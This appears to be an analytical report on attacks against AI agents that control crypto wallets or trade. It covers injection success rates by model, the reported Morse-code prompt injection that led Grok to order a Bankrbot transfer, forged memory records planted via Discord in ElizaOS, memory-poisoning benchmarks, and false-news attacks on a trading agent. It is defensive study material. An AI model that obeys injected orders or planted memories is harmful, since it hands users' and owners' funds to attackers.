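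| Model | Attacks used | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130, from early 2026 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same 1,130 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | The same 1,130 | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same 1,130 | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810, from early 2026 and April | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same 1,810 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
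| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's tracker | 64.7% | Fakti |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 94.3% | iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on one set of attacks and 27.0% on the other, so scores are comparable only within a set. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have safeguards. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large for these differences to explain. Anyone who builds a wallet agent on a self-hosted model may be choosing one on which most of these attacks succeed.

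Fixed tests can hide that gap. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on two sets of injection tasks. Kimi K3 let through 0.0% of attacks on one set and 0.2% on the other, yet its relative K3.1 Pro scored 64.7% on Gray Swan's tracker. The models are not identical, but the difference is more likely due to Gray Swan's attacks being much stronger. The attacker's quality also matters in automated tests. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, found no successful attacks on frontier models. A score of zero from such a program is weak evidence that a model is safe.

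Direct injections now almost always fail in the laboratories' own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% for indirect ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's figures imply rates of 0.01% and 0.21%. In the direct tests, a user tries to override the developer's higher-ranking instructions. Such an attempt is easier to recognise than the request on X, which didn't conflict with anything the agent had been set up to do.

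Operators may not notice failed attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful on average, but no model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs. An operator who relies on refusals as a warning would miss nearly all the attacks.

### When the attacker can try again

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability q, and no attempt affects another. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

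1 − (1 − q)^n

If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 300 attempts, it is about 95%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts would therefore probably fail within a day if an attacker sent one message every 15 minutes.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can be checked against published tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat's coverage of Claude Opus 4.6 give success rates for one attempt and for many. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 adds results for Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts in each scenario.

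| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical screen | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) |
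| Opus 5, operating a graphical screen | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) |

The formula is too high every time, and by the most in the last row. There, Shade succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, which it broke in about 7.5% of attempts on it.

Much of the error arises because some scenarios are easier to break than others. If one of ten scenarios falls to 10% of attempts and the other nine never fall, the average success rate is 1%. The formula then predicts that 100 attempts will break 63% of scenarios, but they will almost certainly break only the weak one, or 10%. The formula always overstates the share broken when scenarios differ in this way, as long as attempts within each scenario are independent. This is only slightly reassuring for operators, because they don't know whether their agent is the weak one, which a few dozen attempts may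 be enough to break.

Attempts within a scenario can also depend on each other, so a hundred rewordings of a trick that has already failed count as far fewer than a hundred independent attempts. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which researchers used two attack programs to harden a small model. One program found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but many were rewordings of a few tricks. As many as 47.5% of new attacks on 40 difficult tasks succeeded against the model retrained on the larger collection, compared with 27.5% for the model retrained on the smaller one.

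Attackers who learn from their failures have the opposite effect, because their later attempts are better than their first. In the same study, stock attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against agents hardened by a better method, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. In the public competition, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of ideas. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

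An attacker can also send one text to many agents. If 10,000 agents read a web page and the attack works on 0.2% of them on average, the expected number of successes is 20, whether or not the outcomes are correlated. Correlation affects only how much the actual number varies. If all the agents run the same model with the same prompt, the attack may work on hundreds of them or on none.

A low success rate protects a wallet only if each attempt costs the attacker enough. As with scanning contracts for flaws, an attack is profitable on average when qV exceeds the cost of an attempt, where q is the success rate and V is now the amount the attacker can take from the wallet. At q = 0.2%, an attempt on a wallet holding $10,000 is worth $20 on average, and a reply on X costs almost nothing. Freysa's fee had reached $449 by the end, but an agent that answers the public for free adds no such cost.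 The wallet's balance is also public on the blockchain, so the attacker can work out V in advance.

Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the system and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points apply less to an agent built on public code. An attacker can install ElizaOS, copy the agent's likely set-up and practise in private. An attack that succeeds on a leading model is also likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's successful attacks, those on the Claude and GPT models worked on the same model at least half the time. The operator may therefore see only one or two attempts, each more likely to succeed than tests of random attempts would predict. Limiting what the wallet can send without approval, by contrast, reduces V however good the attacker's text is.

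## When one bot's output becomes another bot's order

The ElizaOS agent that answered the request on X both read the stranger's text and controlled the wallet. An attack can also pass through two programs, one that only writes text and another that moves money when the right account posts an order. On 4 May 2026, an attacker reportedly got Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, to post such an order. Bankrbot, the Bankr trading service's account for taking orders on X, then sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet tied to Grok's account.

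### The compiler and the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and named it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

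The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy rejects the obvious fix of checking file names. The compiler can't refuse every file in another directory, because users often have good reasons to name one, and refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. He also points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the licence.

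Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

In the 4 May theft, Grok was in the compiler's position. It writes public replies for anyone who asks, and its account also had authority over a wallet. Bankrbot was closer to the operating system, which checked who was asking and let the action through. A post from Grok's account looked the same whether it expressed the account owner's wishes or repeated a stranger's words.

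### How Grok came to have a wallet

Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot. Grok got one in March 2025, after a user asked it to name a new token. It suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), and Bankrbot launched the token on the Base blockchain. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that an account at the time needed 5 million Bankr tokens to launch anything. Grok's wallet did not have enough, so someone from the Bankr community sent them. That transfer expanded what Grok's wallet could do more than a year before the theft.

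Users prompted Grok into launching 16 more tokens. Because Grok was their nominal creator, its wallet received a share of the trading fees, which passed half a million dollars by 13 March 2025. In the spring 2025 newsletter *Grok's Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, mleejr noted that only the login to Grok's X account secured the wallet, and worried that someone might break into the account. But an attacker only needed to get Grok to post the right words.

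According to Bankless, a crypto news outlet, a user did this on 7 March 2025 and got Grok to hand over about 4 ETH of the fees, worth roughly $8,000 at that month's prices. Bankr's pseudonymous founder, 0xDeployer, then announced that the bot would stop responding to Grok to protect its future fees. He gave The Block a similar reason, saying Grok was not built to manage a wallet responsibly.

*Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, an article from a company that makes a prompt-scanning tool, reports a much larger theft from the same month, of about $330,000 in three tokens. It relies on another website, OurCryptoTalk, and states that no post-mortem from Bankr could be found. Such a transfer would be visible on the public ledger, but the article doesn't identify a transaction.

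Reports from the time don't fit such a loss. Neither The Block's article of 13 March nor ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* mentions a theft. The OECD's incident monitor, in *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), classed the episode as a hazard because the press coverage described no actual harm. These omissions are weak evidence, since The Block did not mention the 4 ETH either. The newsletter is better evidence, because mleejr wrote there at around the end of March that Grok still held about 1.2% of all DRB, along with ether from its fees that xAI could sell. A theft through Grok's replies would also have had to happen within about a day of the wallet's creation or get past Bankr's block. The 4 ETH transfer is plausible, but the $330,000 theft should not count as established without a transaction to support it.

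### The theft of 4 May 2026

The attacker deleted the post that started the theft, so different parts of the story rest on very different evidence.

1. *The wallet.* 0xDeployer stated that Bankr had created the wallet automatically, that nobody at xAI administered it, and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr as saying that it holds no keys to the wallet, which conflicts with the account in Base's documentation.
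2. *The membership token.* The wallet held a Bankr Club Membership NFT. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a one-off token that can work like a membership card. Press reports agree that it widened the wallet's transfer rights but disagree on how it got there.
3. *The coded post.* A user posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. This is hearsay, since CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) could not review the deleted post and reconstructed it from other people's posts.
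4. *The decoded order.* Grok reportedly replied in plain English, tagging Bankrbot and telling it to send the tokens. 0xDeployer confirmed that a prompt injection had led Grok to issue a transfer instruction.
5. *The transfer.* Bankrbot reported on X that it had sent 3 billion DRB on Base, and CryptoSlate links to the transaction. The ledger can prove the amount, the two addresses and the time, but not why Bankr's software signed.
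6. *The sale.* The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, according to BeInCrypto. These movements can also be checked on the ledger.

The closest thing to the original text is a rough translation that Grok gave when users later asked. MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026) reports that in this translation, the author told Bankrbot to send the tokens to "my wallet". The full message must have identified the recipient in some other way, because "my wallet" in a post by Grok would normally mean Grok's own. Grok may also have composed the translation from other people's accounts of the theft.

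Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000 to $200,000 because they value the 3 billion tokens at slightly different prices. The attacker probably received less, because selling about 3% of the DRB supply in a market that MEXC's report describes as extremely thin probably caused heavy slippage.

### Where the accounts conflict

In most accounts, the attacker gave Grok's wallet the NFT shortly before the theft. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* credits a post on X for the explanation of the NFT's role. CryptoSlate instead reports that the attacker found the NFT already in the wallet. The ledger records who sent the NFT and when, so it could settle this.

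The NFT's role is harder to establish. BeInCrypto reports that it activated the agent's full transfer capabilities, and MEXC adds that the wallet had only limited transfer ability without it. CryptoSlate, which looked at Bankr's membership page, treats the NFT as only part of the explanation. Only Bankr's code and settings from that day could show whether the wallet would have blocked the transfer without the NFT.

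Accounts also differ on whether the NFT got round the block on Grok. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* claims that it did, by making Grok an authorised user again. According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies to prevent one language model from injecting instructions into another, but his team left this protection out when it rewrote the agent. If so, there was no block to get round. His account is more credible because he was in a position to know and was admitting his own company's mistake. The NFT could still have affected the wallet's transfer rights.

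0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. The DRB Task Force, a group from that community, objected that the attacker had offered the 80% only after its members found out his personal details, and called the whole incident theft. MEXC reported that all the funds were returned to Grok's wallet as ETH and USDC. Both figures could be right if one counts the sale proceeds and the other the tokens' value before the sale, but neither source explains its calculation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) qualifies nearly every step with "reportedly", which is reasonable given how much depends on a deleted post.

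### The 14 wallets of 19 May 2026

Two weeks later, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. It stopped all swaps, transfers and token launches and promised to reimburse the victims. The announcement, which Bitcoinist (2026) reproduces, did not explain how the attacker got in.

The explanation that spread came from a post in Chinese by Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist. He attributed the thefts to social engineering that exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot and led to unauthorised signatures. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) presents this as his analysis, but the post, which The Merkle reproduces, credits "@bankrbot's own reply". That account publishes the company's announcements and also answers users automatically, so the explanation may be a guess generated by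 a language model. News of the earlier theft would have made this an easy guess.

The explanation also fits the facts poorly. Under Bankr's rule, a post by Grok could move money only from Grok's wallet, so the 4 May method can't alone account for 14 wallets. After the first theft, 0xDeployer had said that Bankr now had a stronger block on Grok. The Merkle's article describes a Morse-code message, but Xian's post doesn't mention one, and the detail may have come from coverage of 4 May.

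Other evidence suggests that keys were stolen. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur who lost ether from his wallet, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. Bankr told victims to create new wallets on a clean device and to check their computers and phones for malware. Neither step would be needed if the attacker had ordered the transfers through the bot, although a company that didn't yet know the cause might recommend both as a precaution.

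The loss is uncertain too. The Merkle estimates at least $170,000. Xian found $440,000 in three addresses linked to the attacker, but some of that money may have come from elsewhere. The cause remains unknown until Bankr publishes its logs or a technical account, so it would be wrong to count the breach as a prompt injection.

### Which component failed

The 4 May theft could be blamed on Grok, on Bankrbot or on the rule that connected an X account to a wallet. One way to choose is to ask, for each component, whether changing it alone would have stopped both the transfer and a reworded attempt.

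If Grok had refused to decode the message, or had removed the tag from its reply, Bankrbot would have received no order. But translating Morse code is harmless, and Grok had no wallet tools of its own. The attacker could also have tried another code, or plain text. To prevent the theft reliably, xAI would have had to recognise every phrase that any outside bot might treat as a command. Hardy described the same problem with file names.

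Bankrbot is a better candidate. Its old block on Grok's replies would have stopped the transfer however the attacker worded the message, and if 0xDeployer's account is right, leaving it out was the immediate cause of the loss. But the block covers only Grok. Another chatbot that replies to strangers on X could acquire a Bankr wallet in the same way, and Bankr would have to notice it before an attacker did.

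A limit on amounts or recipients would also have prevented the theft, even if Bankrbot accepted the order as genuine. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes checking each payment's recipient and amount against a mandate registered in advance, regardless of how someone persuaded the agent to pay. But someone has to set the mandate, and nobody was looking after Grok's wallet. After the theft, 0xDeployer pointed wallet owners to optional controls, including a switch that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X. On Grok's wallet, these would probably have stayed off, so Bankr would have had to make strict limits the default.

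Refusing the NFT might also have stopped the transfer, but only if the wallet could not have sent the tokens without it, which is disputed. A safer design would let a gift add rights to a wallet only after the owner accepts it.

Bankr's deepest fault was treating a post from an account as an order from its owner. This works tolerably well for people, whose posts usually express their own wishes unless someone has taken over the account, but it fails for a chatbot that publishes text on request. If Bankr had required the owner to log in and confirm each transfer, Grok's reply would have had no effect, whatever it contained and whichever chatbot had written it. That requirement would make Bankr less convenient, and convenience is much of its appeal.

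Hardy's paper suggests a narrower change. Tymshare first altered its system so the compiler could specify whose authority it was using for each file. A reply on X shows which post it answers, so Bankrbot could have treated Grok's translation as a request from the person who asked for it. It would then have looked for 3 billion DRB in the attacker's own wallet.

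## False memories planted in an agent

In the Grok theft, the attacker's post led directly to the transfer. If an agent stores its history, an attacker can plant text on one day and have somebody else's request trigger the theft on another. Memory injection means placing false entries in that history, which the agent later trusts as its own past. In the notation of Patlan and colleagues, the attacker's text δ ends up in h:

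c* = (p, d, k, h ⊕ δ)

A prompt injection works only while the attacker's text is in the model's context, so a second theft usually needs a second message. A false memory keeps working until someone deletes it, even if the agent restarts, because the software reloads the history from a database. The delay also makes the attack harder for message and transfer filters to catch, because the message that plants the memory doesn't request a transfer and the later request comes from an ordinary user. The victim may also differ. The stranger's request on X cost the agent's owner money, whereas a false memory in an agent that serves many people can redirect any user's payment.

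### Two ways into the history

In a direct memory injection, the attacker gets write access to the agent's database and adds a false memory. Patlan and colleagues tried this on a plugin that helps people send tokens on Cosmos, a group of linked blockchains. They added a line, worded as a user's instruction, telling the agent to send all future transfers to their address. When a user then asked for a transfer on a test network and named the recipient, the agent sent the tokens to the researchers' address instead.

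Planting a false memory requires considerable access. An attacker who breaks into the operator's server may also find the signing key there, and would then have little need for a false memory. The attack makes most sense when an outside company stores the agent's history but not the key. Patlan and colleagues report that many ElizaOS bots use online storage.

In an indirect memory injection, the attacker only needs to get text to the agent, and the agent's own software stores it. If c′ is the context that the attacker manipulated at an earlier step, the later context is

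c* = (p, d, k, h ⊕ c′)

The attack often starts as a prompt injection, but its first aim is a stored entry, and the transfer comes later.

### From a Discord message to a transfer on X

ElizaOS kept one history for all its users, sessions and platforms, and regularly added parts of it to the model's context. Patlan and colleagues used this to carry an attack from one platform to another:

1. The attacker wrote to the agent on Discord. The message began and ended with harmless questions. Between them was text laid out like ElizaOS's own memory records, including the reply the agent should give when asked to transfer ETH, with the attacker's address in it.
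2. The agent answered only the final question, which was about flowers. The software saved the whole message.
3. Another user asked the agent on X to transfer some ETH.
4. The software retrieved the history, including the forged records. The model copied the planted reply, and the wallet plugin sent the ETH to the attacker.

The agent had done nothing suspicious on Discord, so its owner had no failed transfer or strange reply to investigate. The transfer took place on the Sepolia testnet, and Patlan and colleagues give no success rate for repeated attempts. The case shows that an attack by this route is possible, but it does not support press claims of large real losses from memory poisoning.

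### How genuine transfers weakened the defences

An attacker could also benefit from true history. On X, tagging outside text failed as a defence when the owner had recently made a genuine transfer, and Patlan and colleagues report that no other prompt-based defence worked there either.

ElizaOS stored successful transactions and put them back into the context. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so a record of a request followed by a transfer makes another transfer more likely. The model can learn from the record that the agent sends money when asked, but not that only the owner may ask. This example of compliance conflicted with the system prompt, which instructed the model to refuse.

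This weakness arose without any false entries, so deleting them would not remove it. A forged history works in much the same way, except that the attacker chooses the example.

### CrAIBench

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench to measure these effects on a larger scale. It adapts AgentDojo, a simulator in which an agent carries out tasks with tools while an attacker tries to divert it. It has three environments:

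| Environment | Actions | Multi-step tasks | Attacks on them | Single-step tasks | Attacks on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: transfers, staking, deploying contracts | 9 | 25 | 50 | 7 | 14 |
| Trading: trades, orders, providing liquidity | 13 | 78 | 390 | 16 | 80 |
| DAO/NFT: votes, proposals, digital items | 11 | 32 | 124 | 8 | 27 |
| Total | 33 | 135 | 564 | 31 | 121 |

The chain attacks were blunt, for example turning a withdrawal into a deposit. The trading attacks gave plausible reasons, such as a security policy that required buying a different token. The DAO/NFT attacks were the most manipulative, and some claimed that the user had already approved the action (a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes decisions by on-chain votes).

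The researchers tested four models on the multi-step tasks, once with prompt injections and once with false memories. Both attacks used the same core text. The prompt injections added a wrapper that had worked well in earlier research and that named the user and the model, while a neutral phrase introduced the memories. A label marked the retrieved text as data that the model should not obey.

Each model ran with three system prompts. The default prompt had no specific warning, the security prompt warned about risky instructions in memory and tool outputs, and the confirmation prompt told the agent to ask the user before any on-chain action. The attack success rates below pool the results that Patlan and colleagues list for each environment.

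| Model | Prompt injection, all three prompts | Memory, default prompt | Memory, security prompt | Memory, confirmation prompt | Memory, all three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.2% | 92.9% | 92.4% | 61.7% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 94.5% | 76.6% | 48.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.8% | 78.4% | 64.2% | 46.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.4% | 75.4% | 50.5% | 39.5% | 55.1% |

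Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed more than half the false memories. The confirmation prompt helped most, partly because it often kept agents from finishing their tasks. With no attack, GPT-4o mini finished 90% of its tasks under the default prompt and 13% under the confirmation prompt, probably because no simulated user was there to confirm anything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 93% to 75%. Even with the confirmation prompt, false memories succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 60% of the DAO/NFT attacks and 18% of the chain attacks.

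The test software put each false memory straight into the context and presented it as retrieved for the current task. It did not test whether an agent would have stored the entry or whether a search would have found it. The 55.1% therefore estimates how often the model acts on a false memory that has already reached it, and an attacker starting from outside would succeed less often.

The comparison with prompt injection isn't quite fair either. In a transcript that Patlan and colleagues print, the memory arrives in a message from the user, while the prompt injections arrive in the output of tools. Models give more weight to users than to tools, so the placement of the text may explain some of the gap. But real agents do put memories in trusted places. HERMES, an open-source agent, loads them into its system prompt, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues,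 2026).

### Training a model to resist

Patlan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model, on 2,199 blockchain requests, versions of those requests with false memories, and 3,000 harmless tasks. Each example included a short line of reasoning written by GPT-4o.

In the single-step tasks, the number of successful attacks fell from 103 of 121 (85.1%) to two (1.7%). The share of attacked tasks that the model still completed correctly rose from 44.6% to 85.1%. Warnings in the system prompt had stopped only about 30% of the attacks.

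This is a large improvement, but on an easy version of the problem. In a single-step task, the model can compare one request with one action. A multi-step task may require it to look up an earlier transaction or read a file, so it can't ignore everything outside the request. The researchers did not report results for the fine-tuned model on the 135 multi-step tasks. The attacks were also fixed texts, and an attacker who knew about the training could write a different kind of memory.

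### Storing, retrieving and acting

For an outside attacker, the chance that one attempt leads to a theft at the next relevant request is

P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

CrAIBench measures only the last factor. Later studies have measured the others, mostly on general assistants that don't hold wallets.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid attack text in documents that a user might give an assistant, such as news articles and legal filings. One model proposed wordings and another criticised the failures until they had a template that worked across many documents. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in only 15 of the 200 tests in which the memory was meant to influence an agent's actions.

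In later sessions, assistants that had retrieved a false memory took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this separately from storage, so a model with a high rate may still be hard to attack if it seldom stores false memories. When a separate program managed the memory, the full attack chain succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests of conversational behaviour. These results support Patlan and colleagues' claim that models act on false memories, and show that current models differ greatly in how readily they store them.

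The software around the model also affects how often these attacks succeed. Dash and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in HERMES and in OpenClaw, another open-source agent. HERMES stored the false entry in 67% of tests, and 65% of the stored entries affected a later session. For OpenClaw, the figures were 34% and 17%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memories automatically, while OpenClaw looks them up only when the model calls a search tool.

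Even a 5% success rate may make an attack worthwhile, because a stored entry can take effect on any later relevant request. If it has a 17% chance of doing so each time, the chance that it works at least once in ten requests is 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%. As with repeated prompt injections, this estimate is too high if some entries never work.

Dash and colleagues also tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best of them, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks that contained commands or repeated the same claim many times, but only 43% of those written as plausible facts or records of past success. A document might state, for instance, that a service has moved its login page, which leaves little to find for a detector that looks for commands. Retraining two of the detectors on memory attacks and adapting PromptArmor to such attacks helped only modestly or not at all.

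Users may not notice the entry either. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tested personal agents and found that every model and framework in the study sometimes saved false information from emails without telling the user.

### Whether a full memory dilutes the attack

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest objection to the high success rates. The study repeated MINJA, an earlier attack in which an ordinary user plants false records just by asking an agent questions. The agent answered questions about hospital patients, and the attacker tried to make it confuse one patient with another.

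With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of tests on GPT-4o mini. With six legitimate entries already stored, two of them about the patient in question, it succeeded in about 7%. The agent retrieved only the three entries most similar to each question, and the legitimate ones crowded out the false ones. When the researchers planted four false entries and let the agent retrieve ten, enough to include its entire memory, the rate rose to 38%. They tested only one pair of patients. *SMSR* (2026) reports the same dilution effect and derives a formal guarantee from it.

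Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, found much less dilution. They gave a data-analysis agent 100 harmless records and 10 that recommended unsafe shortcuts, then sent it 12 ordinary requests. The unsafe records made up 9% of the memory but 47.9% of the records retrieved (23 of 48), because the researchers had worded them like common tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues similarly reworded false memories to resemble likely user requests. A large memory therefore protects an agent only if its genuine entries match the next request better than the attacker's do. A newly launched agent, or one that has made few transfers, has little of this protection.

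MemoryGraft is weaker evidence of actual harm. Srivastava and He measured what the agent retrieved, but not how often it then did something unsafe. Their attack also needed the agent to run code from a document, and that code built the whole memory store, including the harmless records. An attacker who can run code on a wallet agent's computer probably has quicker ways to steal.

Genuine records protected the hospital agent but weakened the defences of the ElizaOS agent. Both results make sense if the model copies past examples. The hospital records contained the right answer to a similar question, so copying them was safe. The ElizaOS records contained a transfer, which was safe to copy only if the new request came from someone authorised to make it.

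### What tracking the source would fix

One defence is to judge each entry by its content before storing it. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used a model to help score how much the agent should trust each entry. With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, which left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 and gave each the maximum trust score, although 54 of them were malicious. In *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark covering ten agents, false memories shifted the answer in 55% to 67% of tests without a defence. Filtering the memory cut the rate to 27%, but only to 37% for the hardest attacks.

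An alternative is to record where each entry came from. Srivastava and He proposed, but did not test, having the agent sign each record of a successful task with a private key and ignore any record without a valid signature. This would stop the direct attack on the Cosmos plugin, provided the attacker could write to the database but not use the key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that secure hardware can stop the computer's operator from altering an agent's memory. However, neither hardware nor cryptography can verify that an authentic entry is true.

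Signatures also fail when the agent rewrites an attacker's text in its own words. If it summarises a malicious page and stores the summary, the signature is valid because the agent wrote the entry. Azarafrooz (2026) calls a similar loss of origin "semantic laundering" in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) deals with this by also recording which older entries influenced each new one, with a score that estimates how strong each influence was. If every link in a chain from an outside source scores above a threshold, the software treats the new entry as untrusted and refuses sensitive actions that rely on it. In the paper's simulation, signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack, and the full system stopped all three. The simulation fixed the attacker's behaviour in advance and used no real model, so it tests the threshold rule more than the scoring.

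The scoring is the weak part. If the first link scores 0.9 and each further rewriting cuts the score by 30%, the fifth link scores 0.9 × 0.7^4, or about 0.22, and a threshold of 0.30 would miss it. Ouyang and Hou calculate that allowing for five rewritings would require a threshold of 0.10, but a lower threshold also marks more harmless memories as untrusted.

Source tracking could have stopped the attack from Discord to X if the software had also prevented one user's messages from setting the recipient of another user's payment. The label "written by a Discord user" would have been accurate, but it would not have helped without that rule. Dash and colleagues did not study memory shared between users, which let the ElizaOS attack spread.

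Tracking the source of each memory would not help with the genuine transfers that made a stranger's request look normal, since they came from the owner. It could even make the record of a past theft seem trustworthy. If an agent obeys a stranger once and stores the transfer as a success, the record is authentic, so the agent may sign it and use it as an example the next time.

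## False news and false prices fed to trading agents

An agent can also lose money when no attacker has given it instructions or altered its memory. Suppose its owner tells it to sell a token on serious bad news, and a stranger falsely posts that thieves have emptied the project's treasury. The agent follows its owner's instruction and sells. Information injection is the use of false evidence like this, which an agent acts on while following its own rules.

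False news reaches the agent in its outside data, just as an indirect prompt injection does, so the two attacks differ only in the content of the text. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the owner would want the agent to act on the text if it were true. If thieves had emptied the treasury, the owner would want the agent to sell, so a made-up report of the theft is false news. A stranger's "send 0.001 ETH to this address" is a prompt injection, because no fact about the world would make it an order from the owner.

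A prompt injection can make an agent send its funds straight to the attacker. An information injection leads the agent to make an ordinary trade, so the attacker has to trade too in order to profit, for example by buying a token before misled agents push up its price.

People have long made money from human investors by spreading false news. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes the best-known false report, from April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. An attacker targeting trading agents can test false reports in private first, as with prompt injections, and one post may lead many agents running the same model to make the same trade at about the same time.

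### One false post against a trading agent

Wang and Saxena built a small trend-following agent around OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. For each stock, the agent receives prices, standard technical indicators, its current position and a block of news, and replies with BUY, SELL or HOLD and a number of shares. They recorded its decision on ordinary data, then added one false item to the news and ran the agent again. They counted the attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. In 150 repeat runs with no false item, the decision never changed, so random variation does not explain the results.

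The attacker in this study can only post text in public. The main test used 25 false texts of five kinds and 20 attacks written as instructions, such as orders to ignore the trading policy. It covered 15 US stocks with ten runs each. Further tests brought the total to about 10,000 decisions.

| Text added to the news | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | Police arrested the chief executive overnight | 79.1% |
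| False indicators | An invented panel of favourable technical signals | 64.8% |
| Several supposed sources | A commentator, a newsletter and traders all point to buying | 61.6% |
| Selected evidence | Good news only, with a request to consider nothing else | 52.5% |
| Mood | Traders have turned against the stock | 50.7% |
| All false information | | 61.7% |
| Instruction-style attacks | Claims of authority, orders to ignore the policy | 13.8% |

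Two texts of about 30 words changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. One reported the chief executive's arrest, and the other the finance chief's resignation after admitting to inflated revenue. In a test on three stocks, a false item still succeeded every time when mixed in with up to 240 harmless headlines.

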